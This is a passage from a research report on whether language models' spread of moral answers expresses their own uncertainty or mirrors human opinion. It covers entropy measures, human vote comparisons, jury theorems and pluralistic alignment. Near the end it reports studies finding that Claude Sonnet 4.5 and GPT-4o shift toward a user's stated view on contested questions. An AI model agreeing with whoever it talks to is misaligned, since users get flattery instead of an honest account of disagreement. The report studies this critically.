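The researchers used six wordings of each scenario, made from three templates with the actions in both orders. They sampled five or ten replies per wording at a temperature of 1, sorted the replies with a set of matching rules, and averaged the results across wordings. The entropy of this average is the model's overall uncertainty about the scenario.

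That uncertainty can come from within each wording or from differences between wordings. If p_z is the distribution for wording z, p̄ is the average over the six, and H is entropy, then

H(p̄) = (1/6) Σ H(p_z) + (1/6) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

Scherrer and colleagues reported the first term on the right as the average entropy within a wording, and 1 minus the second term as the model's consistency. The table applies the formula to three invented models deciding whether to tell a white lie.

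| Probability of telling the lie, in three wordings and in the other three | Overall entropy | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The first two models both average 0.5, but only the first could have a credence of 0.5. The second model's answer depends on the wording, so its average is as meaningless as the average of a model that always favours the letter A.

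In MoralChoice, most of the 28 models chose the better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. This fits both readings, because people would probably divide on the ambiguous scenarios and a careful thinker would probably be unsure about them. MoralChoice has no human vote shares for these scenarios, so we can't tell from it whether a model's uncertainty follows the size of the split among people.

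Among the exceptions, three small OpenAI models answered each wording of a question confidently but changed their answers between wordings, like the second model in the table. Seven mostly larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, usually had a clear preference even in ambiguous scenarios. Their average entropy was 0.7, equivalent to about an 80/20 split. Four of these seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made similar choices, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between every pair. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any of the open models or those from AI21 Labs. All four would refuse to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models preferences of their own. A model with a moral view would be expected to make stable choices on questions without a clear answer, but such choices could also come from guidelines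 that the companies share.

However, in some low-ambiguity scenarios about sports and games, at least seven models strongly preferred the worse action, such as faking a foul to win a free throw. Preferring to fake the foul is strange as a moral judgement but reasonable as a guess about what basketball players do.

Later models' answers vary less. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied the same entropy measure to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that they mostly gave the same answer each time, with o3 the most variable. But the prompts required a clear stance, which ruled out replies that expressed doubt.

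### Comparing the spread with human votes

A direct test of the population reading needs many human judgements of each dilemma. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses judgements from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters judge whether they were in the wrong. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, about 32 each. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell every post in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum.

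They put each dilemma to ten models, as many times as there were human judgements of it, and measured

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's replies that say it|

With two possible answers, the gap between the split of a model's replies and the split of human votes is the total variation distance. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. All the models came close to the human votes when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' gap rose to 0.34. If people split exactly 50/50, a gap of 0.34 means the model's replies split 84/16.

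One-sided answers would produce this pattern whatever their cause. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% do. The result is good evidence against reading the sampled answers as a population estimate, but not that the models were confident. A model with a credence of 0.6 would produce the same pattern if it always gave the answer with the higher credence.

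In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) report several attempts to close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 0.34 at a temperature of 0 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1, so the match depended partly on the sampling setting. Having the model answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders didn't bring it closer to human opinion than the best GPT models. Drawing replies from a mixture of models brought the gap to 0.22. Adding moral values to each prompt, drawn at random in proportion to how often people had cited them in similar dilemmas, worked much better. The gap fell to 0.08 overall, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divisive dilemmas. The models could therefore produce a human-like spread of verdicts, but the variety came from the human values in the prompts, not from the models' own probabilities.

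*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but have only a weak preference between swerving and staying on course. If the models' probabilities were estimates of how people would answer, they should be far more lopsided on group size than on swerving. Most models were about equally confident on both. Confidence depended much more on the model than on the issue, with Google's Gemma models generally confident and Meta's Llama models less so.

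In the same study, the researchers randomly switched off parts of each model's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier words in the text, while the model was answering. This raised the overall entropy and, at the higher of two settings, brought the choices of 24 of the 32 models closer to people's. Random interference adds no information about human opinion, so a closer match may show only that a model has become less decisive.

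Besides spreading their answers too little, models sometimes favour a different answer from most people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the contested pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues. In several cases, most of the models chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. Raising the temperature couldn't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. These consistent priorities fit a model's own stance better than a poor forecast of human opinion, although a model with a mistaken picture of public opinion could also make consistent errors.

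Models do better when asked to predict what people would do. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models' predictions of whether people would report a crime ranked a sample of cases almost as human annotators did, with a rank correlation above 0.90, but were off by 23 percentage points on average. The models can therefore follow, at least roughly, how human responses vary from case to case, which makes it harder to treat their unprompted moral verdicts as the same kind of prediction.

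### Indecision and neutral answers

The kidney experiments also measured hesitation more directly. In a simpler set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. Over 60 repetitions, the models did so in between 0.24% (Llama 3.3) and 6.19% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of theirs. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it throughout the set, but most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

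Of the two human results, the 17.31% measures disagreement between people, while a choice of the coin shows one person's hesitation. For the models, the equivalent of the first figure is variation between runs, which a decisive model can lack even if its credence is close to 0.5. The coin is better evidence about credences because a model that considered the two patients equally deserving would have an obvious reason to choose it. The models rarely did, which suggests either that they had a definite view or that their training discourages noncommittal replies when a prompt requests a decision.

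Training can make models indecisive more often without making them indecisive in the same cases as people. The researchers trained four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each person. After training, the models often chose to flip a coin, which they had never done before. But over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had. Models could make these errors and still have an overall rate of indecision similar to people's, so the population reading has to be tested one question at a time.

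How often a model stays neutral also depends on its role. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions with two defensible answers from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, social norms, matters of taste and open scientific questions. Five models answered the questions directly, judged prepared arguments for each side, and judged debates between two copies of a model. The models were often neutral when they answered directly and could choose "debatable" or a similar reply. They declared far fewer ties when they compared two arguments. Without the neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side when answering directly.

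If neutrality expressed a credence near 0.5, it should have carried over from one role to another. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence against the credence reading, because a judge may prefer the better argument without thinking its conclusion more likely, and the models did tend to reward good reasoning and presentation. "Debatable" is also hard to interpret as a measure of uncertainty. A model that gives this reply every time has an entropy of zero, and the reply could mean that people disagree, that the model is unsure, or that its developers want it to stay out of the dispute.

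For the questions with known human votes, Radharapu and colleagues found that judges with lower entropy were further from the human distribution. This was almost inevitable because they had selected questions on which no more than 70% of people agreed. When people are evenly divided, any move away from 50/50 lowers a model's entropy and increases its distance from the human distribution. The finding confirms that the judges were too decisive to represent the voters, but it doesn't show that their entropy would rise and fall with human disagreement on a broader set of questions.

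### Stability under rewording

A credence shouldn't depend on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The table shows how often a verdict changed, averaged over the models. The last three rows come from a smaller sample.

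| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt run again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
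| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

Small edits had no more effect than running the prompt again, as the credence reading predicts. The effect of point of view is harder to judge, because a first-person account gives one side of a quarrel and a sensible reader may discount it. Moving the instructions, however, adds no information about the dilemma and leaves the Reddit users' votes the same, so the resulting changes count clearly against both a stable credence and a stable population estimate, and equally so. The 55% figure is less reliable because another model classified the free-form replies, and two people sorting them into the five verdicts agreed only 66% of the time.

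The researchers also tested whether variation across runs predicts which verdicts will change. For 200 dilemmas, they ran each prompt 15 times. They calculated the entropy of the verdicts from 14 runs and used the remaining run as the baseline for counting changes, so that one chance result couldn't affect both measures. The correlation between entropy and the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Verdicts on high-entropy dilemmas were roughly twice as likely to change under rewording as verdicts on low-entropy ones.

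This gives some support for reading the spread as a sign of the model's own uncertainty, because people's answers are also least stable on the questions they find hardest. But a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation and one of 0.49 for 24%, so most of the instability has other sources. A model without beliefs would show the same pattern if its scores for two verdicts were so close that a small change in the prompt could reverse their order. The study doesn't compare the spread with the size of the human majority, so it doesn't test whether the spread follows human disagreement.

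Steady answers can be misleading. GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts in three runs on 96.1% of dilemmas, the highest figure of the four models, yet 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system message. Like the small models in MoralChoice, it was confident within a prompt but inconsistent between prompts. The temperature of 0.4 also made all the models look steadier than their probabilities implied, since it turns a 70/30 split between two verdicts into 89/11.

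Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. In the three whose reasoning was visible, verdicts agreed across the different instructions for 38% of the dilemmas that always prompted the model to recheck its conclusion, compared with 76% of those that never did. Rechecking probably reflects the difficulty of a dilemma rather than causing verdicts to change, and it may be a better measure of hesitation than how often a verdict comes up.

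### Whether the judgements fit together

A credence should also fit the model's other judgements. If a model rates cruelty as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disloyalty, it should rate cruelty as worse than disloyalty. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on pairs of acts that violate different moral principles. They asked each model which act was worse and read the probabilities of the two answers from the first token. They ran 12 sets of comparisons per model, covering six levels of severity with the acts in both orders.

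In 60% of the 60 sets, the model gave at least half the probability in every pair to the answer that matched a single ranking. Only 13% passed when the researchers required at least 90% of the probability to follow the ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

Another test bears on both readings at once. Suppose that everyone in a population ranks three acts, A, B and C, consistently. Nobody can then hold all three of the views that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Each person holds at most two of them, so the shares of people who hold each view must satisfy

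P(A worse than B) + P(B worse than C) + P(C worse than A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies to the credences of a single coherent thinker who is unsure which ranking is right. If a model gives each of the three views a probability of 0.8, they sum to 2.4, so the numbers can't be coherent credences or the vote shares of a population whose members all have consistent rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture of consistent rankings could produce each set of probabilities, which requires meeting this limit and other conditions. Only 22% of the sets passed. A failure doesn't strictly rule out a population estimate, because real people are sometimes inconsistent too. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less coherent.

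Reversing the order of the acts changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, the problems mostly disappeared. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. They all put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. Averaging over wordings is a standard way to remove noise, and MoralChoice does it too. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, it produced coherent rankings, close to most people's, that matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

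## Whether the share of people who hold a view should set confidence in it

A credence and a population share can differ in meaning and still deserve the same value. If a reliable forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, a listener with no other information should also be 60% confident of rain. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this treating the forecaster as an expert and writes the condition as

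P(H | the advisor's probability for H is x) = x

If a model could treat the public as an expert on morality in this sense, the share of people who accept a moral claim would be the right credence in it. But Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even towards forecasters. For example, someone who hears a forecast of raining eggplants should conclude that the forecaster is crazy. Public opinion might still be good evidence about a moral claim, in which case it should influence the model's credence without determining it.

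### Disagreement between equals

The best argument for giving weight to other people's opinions starts from cases where two equally able people reach different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) retells a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Some friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates in their head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have been equally good at such sums in the past, and neither has reason to think either is unusually sharp or dull tonight. Christensen thinks each should be about as confident in the other's figure as in their own.

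Elga defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. On this view, when I learn that someone disagrees with me, my credence that I am right should equal my earlier credence that I would be right if we disagreed. If I consider the other person my peer, meaning that I expect us to be equally likely to be right, that credence is 0.5. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then after 100 disagreements that friend could expect to have been right in about 70 and conclude that they were the better judge. This would be absurd, because the two friends have only compared verdicts.

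The main reply comes from another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, who argues that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. In one of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. When they meet, they split the difference at 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that 0.8 is now reasonable for them. Some defenders of equal weight answer that it is, since the agreement of a competent colleague is evidence even when it misleads. Others say that splitting the difference was a reasonable response to the disagreement, although the resulting belief still reflects the earlier mistake. Kelly's point matters for models because a population share contains only people's verdicts. A model that copied the share would discard everything else it had learned about the question, including the arguments.

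Averaging people's credences can give the share of people who hold a view. If 60 people are certain that a claim is true and 40 are certain that it is false, their average credence is 0.60. But averaging leaves out the support that agreement adds when people have separate evidence. If two people start out undecided and each reaches 0.7 from separate evidence, their average is 0.7, while combining the evidence gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², a credence of 0.84. Elga, who does not recommend simple averaging either, thinks that if 99 people whom I consider my peers at arithmetic all get the same answer and I get a different one, I should become extremely confident in theirs.

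### What a 60/40 vote is worth

Elga traces this effect of numbers to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it, Condorcet's theorem covers majority votes between two options by people who are competent and judge independently. Under the same assumptions, one can calculate how much a vote should change a credence. If each judge has a probability c of being right, then

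odds after the vote = odds before × (c / (1 − c))^(votes for − votes against)

Suppose 100 judges, each right 55% of the time, vote 60 to 40 for a claim that had an even chance of being true before the vote. Each vote for the claim multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each vote against divides them by the same number. The lead of 20 votes therefore multiplies the odds by (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55, so the credence should be 55/56, or about 0.98.

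| Independent judges | Vote | Chance that each is right | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 60 to 40 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 to 4,900 | 0.55 | over 0.99 |

The first five votes all have a 60% share in favour, yet the credences range from 0.02 to 0.98. The share equals the credence only for the ten judges, by coincidence. For judges of a given ability, the strength of the evidence depends on the lead in votes, so a 51% majority among 10,000 judges is stronger evidence than a 60% majority among 100. The final credence also depends on the starting one. Someone who gave the claim a credence of 0.1 before the first vote should end up at 0.86.

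The vote of 3 to 2 also shows roughly what 100 opinions are worth when people influence one another. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the average of n opinions varies about as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.19, 100 opinions are worth about five, and the credence drops from 0.98 to 0.55. Polling a million people would hardly help, because the number of effective opinions can never exceed 1/r, which is about 5.3.

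Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) describe the assumption of independence as "notoriously violated" and blame it for the conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Under assumptions they consider more defensible, they prove that large crowds can be wrong but do better than small groups. Their result is a good reason to take a large majority seriously, but it doesn't provide a rule for turning the majority's size into a credence.

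### Independence and competence in moral judgement

Moral judgements about eating meat are independent only if one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real moral opinions are far from independent, because people absorb them from parents, religions, schools and laws. The Encyclopedia's entry on disagreement notes that religious, political and philosophical beliefs correlate with where people grew up and which schools they attended. Fifty million adults raised in the same food culture may provide only as much evidence about the ethics of eating meat as a handful of people who judged independently. Discussion can expose bad arguments, but it also spreads the mistakes that survive. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence.

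Competence is harder to establish. It means that people get moral questions of the relevant kind right more often than a coin toss would. Without an answer key, anyone who estimates how often people are right has to rely partly on their own moral views. Elga illustrates this with two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

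One could object that Ann is assuming she is right and should set aside all the questions they dispute before judging Beth. Elga replies that this would remove so much of Ann's moral outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. If that is right, the jury formula cannot be applied to deep moral disagreements, because c has no definite value. Elga adds that people who share most of their moral views should defer to one another more than they usually do.

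Researchers can check some signs of competence without knowing the moral truth, such as whether respondents know the relevant facts, give the same answer when asked again, and benefit from the answer they give. Most people who are asked about meat eat it, so they have an interest in its being acceptable, which could push many of them towards the same mistake. In the table, when judges are right only 45% of the time, a 60% majority is strong evidence against the claim it supports. The majorities that once accepted slavery may have been made up of such judges, but we can only say so because we have other reasons to think slavery wrong.

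### How far the flat-Earth case carries

Wagner and Abend use the survey about Earth's shape to argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should base its probability on that evidence rather than on the share of people who hold a view, because people can be misinformed. They add that whether a crowd is wise depends on the subject.

The flat-Earth case is persuasive because there is excellent evidence besides people's opinions. Satellite photographs would show a round Earth even if 90% of Americans thought it was flat. But a credence of 0.10 in a flat Earth would be unreasonable even on the opinions alone. An 8-to-1 vote against it among the many people with a view would be overwhelming evidence if those people were even slightly competent and fairly independent.

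If there are moral truths, the arguments on some moral questions are much better evidence than the share of people who hold a view. For example, if 10% of a population approved of slavery, that would be no reason to have a credence of 0.10 that slavery is acceptable. Whether eating meat is acceptable is a harder question. No decisive evidence settles it, and thoughtful people who know the arguments still disagree, so their opinions may be a larger part of the available evidence.

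Even then, the opinions may support a credence near 50% instead of one equal to the share. According to the argument for disagreement scepticism in the Encyclopedia's entry, keeping a controversial belief is irrational when many able people have long studied the question without agreeing and those on one's own side are in no better position to judge. Someone who accepts this argument should be unsure about meat both when the public is split 60/40 and when it is split 80/20. The argument is itself controversial, which gives its supporters a reason to doubt it.

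Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that jury theorems assume one option is objectively correct, so the jury calculation doesn't apply for people who deny that there are moral truths. Its replacement depends on the kind of denial. Suppose that 80% of a country's adults consider eating meat acceptable.

- Error theorists think that all claims of moral wrongness are false, so their credence that eating meat is wrong should be 0 in every country.
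- Some relativists think that "acceptable" means "accepted in this society". For them, the survey makes it almost certain that eating meat is acceptable there, so their credence should be close to 1.
- Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes. On simple versions of this view, the statement has no truth value for the votes to be evidence about, though a number could still measure how strong someone's attitude is.

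None of these positions supports a credence of 0.80. But someone who denies moral truth can still use 0.80 as a weight in a public decision, as Szabo and Modgil do.

### Asking people what others will say

A vote alone can't show whether the majority is well informed or has made a common mistake. The behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec devised the Bayesian Truth Serum, which can help because it collects each person's prediction of other people's answers along with their own answer. Prelec and colleagues later proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

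A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. The table uses invented percentages to compare this question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. For each question, the respondents start out undecided about whether the city is the capital, but they know how people would answer if it were and if it were not.

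| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would say yes if it were the capital | 90% | 60% |
| Share who would say yes if it were not | 60% | 30% |
| Actual share who say yes | 60% | 60% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 73% | 46% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes are identical, but the predictions reveal the right answer to each question. In the Philadelphia case, people who answer yes think Philadelphia is probably the capital and predict that 78% will say yes. Those who answer no think it probably isn't, but still predict 66% because they know the mistake is common. Every prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 60%, so it lies between them. The actual share is one of those two figures, and which one it is shows whether the claim is true.

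The Bayesian Truth Serum turns the same comparison into a score for each answer:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions instead of adding them. In the Philadelphia case, the minority answer, "no", scores 0.42, and "yes" scores −0.20.

On moral questions, the same method could show that a minority view is more common than people think. If 20% of adults think eating meat is wrong but the average prediction is 10%, "wrong" is the surprisingly popular answer. The people who object might have noticed something that most others have missed, and know that others have missed it. Or they might rarely mention their objection, so that people underestimate how many of them there are. The method selects "wrong" in both cases, but the result bears on whether eating meat is wrong only in the first. Respondents would also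 need some idea of how many people would object if eating meat were wrong and how many would object if it were not, and it is hard to see where they could get those figures.

The method needs many respondents who have different information, so it suits surveys of people better than repeated samples from one language model. It still gives researchers a good reason to record both a model's own answer and its prediction of the public's answer. If they combine the two into one number, they lose the comparison the method depends on.

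### Training confidence to match annotators

Some researchers train models so that their confidence in a view matches the share of people who hold it. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* for three tasks: detecting sarcasm, telling positive from negative sentiment, and detecting offensive posts. Three to six people had labelled each text. For each text, the model writes a label, a short rationale and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1.

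Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example replies whose rationales GPT-4o wrote with access to the annotators' votes. A unanimous label counts three times as much in this training as one with a 3–2 vote, while the rationale counts five times as much for the divided text, so the model learns labels mainly from clear cases and reasons for disagreement mainly from unclear ones. In the second stage, the model writes several replies to each text, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. One part of the reward is for the quality of the rationale, as graded by GPT-4o-mini. The other is for confidence:

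reward = 1 − |probability the model gives a label − share of annotators who chose it|

In one example, a post compares a mayor to "a Soy version of Justin Trudeau", and 60% of the annotators called it offensive. Before training, the Qwen3 model labelled the post inoffensive with a confidence of 0.95, so its probability for "offensive" was 0.05 and its reward was 0.45. After training, it labelled the post offensive with a confidence of 0.75, and its reward was 0.85.

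The table gives the average distance between the models' probabilities and the annotators' shares. "Majority labels" means ordinary training on the most common label, and "with confidence" means the example replies also included a rationale and a confidence score.

| Model and task | Untrained | Majority labels | With confidence | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B), sarcasm | 0.423 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
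| Qwen3 (8B), sentiment | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3 (8B), offensiveness | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), sarcasm | 0.394 | 0.313 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), sentiment | 0.221 | 0.188 | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), offensiveness | 0.316 | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.169 |

The full method had the smallest distance in every row and slightly higher accuracy against the majority label than ordinary training. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from including confidence in the example replies, the simplest part of the method. Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks. A Qwen3 model trained only on offensive posts had a distance of 0.265 on sarcasm, compared with 0.423 for the untrained model, though the simpler training with confidence had an even lower distance of 0.243.

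Lu and colleagues describe the result as better expression of uncertainty and less overconfidence. In this report's terms, the trained score is a population estimate. A score of 0.75 for "offensive" predicts that about three quarters of people like the annotators would choose that label. This is useful to a moderator, and it may be close to the fact of interest, since whether a post is offensive depends partly on whether it offends people. The shape of the Earth doesn't depend on what people think. If a developer used the same reward with the flat-Earth survey and left out the people who were unsure, the model would learn to be about 89% confident that Earth is round.

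The score isn't an exact estimate of the share either. A reward based on absolute distance is highest, on average, for the median of the possible vote shares, which can differ from the mean. If 70% of a large population would call a post offensive, the median result among five randomly chosen annotators is four votes, so stating 0.8 would get a higher average reward than stating the true share, 0.7. Squaring the distance would fix this, because the mean would then get the highest average reward.

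## Whether models should answer in the proportions people do

If 80% of a country's adults accept eating meat, a developer could train a model to call it acceptable in 80% of conversations. The answers would then be an estimate of public opinion by design, whatever they represented before. Whether matching public opinion is a good aim depends mainly on who reads the answers and how they use them.

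### The case for matching a population

Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as people in a chosen population are.

They argue that people's values differ and that training a model on averaged preferences treats these differences as noise. They list uses in which a model stands in for a population: simulating how groups behave, trying out a survey on simulated respondents, designing survey questions, and studying the internet as a cultural record. In each, the researcher wants to learn about people, and a model that always gave the majority's answer would be a bad substitute for them.

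Sorensen and colleagues also admit several limits. A model that answers in the proportions people do will give harmful answers as often as people do. If 3% of a population thinks that violence against some minority is justified, a model that matches the population and gets the question in a million conversations will endorse the violence in about 30,000. They suggest that developers could first rule out unreasonable answers, but the model would then no longer match the population exactly. If a harmful view is popular, developers also can't rule it out on the grounds that few people hold it.

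Matching people's proportions also requires choosing which population to match. If 80% of adults in one country accept eating meat and 34% do in another, a chatbot with users in both can't match both with a single distribution. For many open-ended questions, nobody has collected any answers to match. Random answers are also a problem where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour. A model that says "acceptable" 80% of the time and "not acceptable" 20% of the time will contradict itself in 32% of pairs of conversations (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

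The same paper restates its definition by calling such a model "well-calibrated" with respect to the population's answers. This wording makes it easy to mistake the probabilities for the model's own credences, because "calibrated" can also mean that answers are correct as often as their probabilities imply. If people split 80/20 on each of 100 moral questions and a model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.80 every time, it is perfectly calibrated to the population even if the majority is right on only 50 of them.

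### What a single user sees

Someone who asks the matched model once whether eating meat is acceptable gets a flat "yes" with probability 0.8 and a flat "no" with probability 0.2. Neither reply shows that anyone disagrees, and a user who gets "no" can't tell that most other users got "yes". Sorensen and colleagues note that models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that the advice affects people's judgements.

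Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, take the objection further by distinguishing the marginal distribution of a model's answers, across all its users, from the conditional distribution, across users who have expressed a particular view. Post-trained models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, and a model that always did so would reproduce the spread of its users' opinions without ever showing a user any disagreement.

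Suppose that 80% of users tell a model that they accept eating meat and 20% say they don't. The table compares a model that agrees with every user to one that answers at random in those proportions.

| Model | "Acceptable" to users who accept it | "Acceptable" to users who don't | "Acceptable" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Answers in proportion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

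A test that pools all the conversations can't distinguish these models. Repeating the question, once with each view stated in the prompt, would show which model agrees with whatever view it is given.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view and scored poorly on a measure of whether they changed position for good reasons. The researchers want models to mark the limits of any view they express, to point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change position when given arguments but not when the user simply insists. They accept that population-level measures are still needed, but think these don't show how a model handles disagreement in a conversation.

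### Showing the disagreement in one reply

Overton pluralism avoids the problem of the single reply by including every reasonable answer in that reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked about eating meat, an Overton-pluralistic model would give the arguments for and against it in every conversation.

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Either condition is enough, so the definition includes popular answers with no evidence behind them and well-supported answers that few people accept. They propose finding reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies and setting a minimum level of support, possibly with further restrictions for safety.

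Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that post-training moves models toward presenting several views in one answer. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 (7B), five times each, and had GPT-4 classify each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the post-trained model's replies presented both. The post-trained model's five replies to a question were also much more likely to fall into the same category.

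Lake and colleagues also tested whether the post-trained model had lost anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, when a base-model reply contained information missing from the post-trained model's reply, GPT-4 generally rated the base-model reply as unhelpful. They conclude that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from removing poor content and merging several answers into one longer reply. This is plausible, but they tested small models that are now old, and a judge that favors polished replies may mark down an unusual opinion because it is clumsily worded.

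Their finding makes evidence from multiple-choice surveys harder to interpret. A model that presents both sides of an issue when it can write freely must pick one option on a survey. If it always picks the same one, its answer distribution looks completely one-sided, and the survey result would be weak evidence of how the model presents the issue to users.

Presenting both sides can also be misleading. One of the 434 questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a balanced answer would be a bad one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could guard against false balance by giving "the support or certainty for each reasonable answer". Support is a population share and certainty is a credence, so giving a number without specifying which it is would recreate the original ambiguity for the user.

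A reply can also give two sides very unequal space. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), existing studies measure Overton pluralism by how many of a set of values a model's outputs cover, or by how much a group of people agrees with what the model writes. The paper measures how prominent each theme is. This would distinguish a reply about meat with four paragraphs on nutrition and one clause on animal suffering from a reply that treats the two evenly, although both cover the same considerations.

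### Where proportional answers are needed

A researcher who wants to simulate 1,000 survey respondents needs about 800 who accept eating meat and 200 who don't. If the model gave 1,000 balanced replies instead, they wouldn't help the researcher predict the survey's results. In a simulation of a town arguing over meat-free school lunches, each resident also has to hold a particular view, and the outcome may depend on how many hold each one.

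Many other questions about public opinion don't require random answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the state might vote on a ballot measure. The model's best answer is a percentage. Even a simulation doesn't need a model whose own probabilities match the population's. The model could state a distribution, and ordinary software could randomly assign each simulated person a view from it. Since current models describe distributions better than they sample from them, this would often be more accurate.

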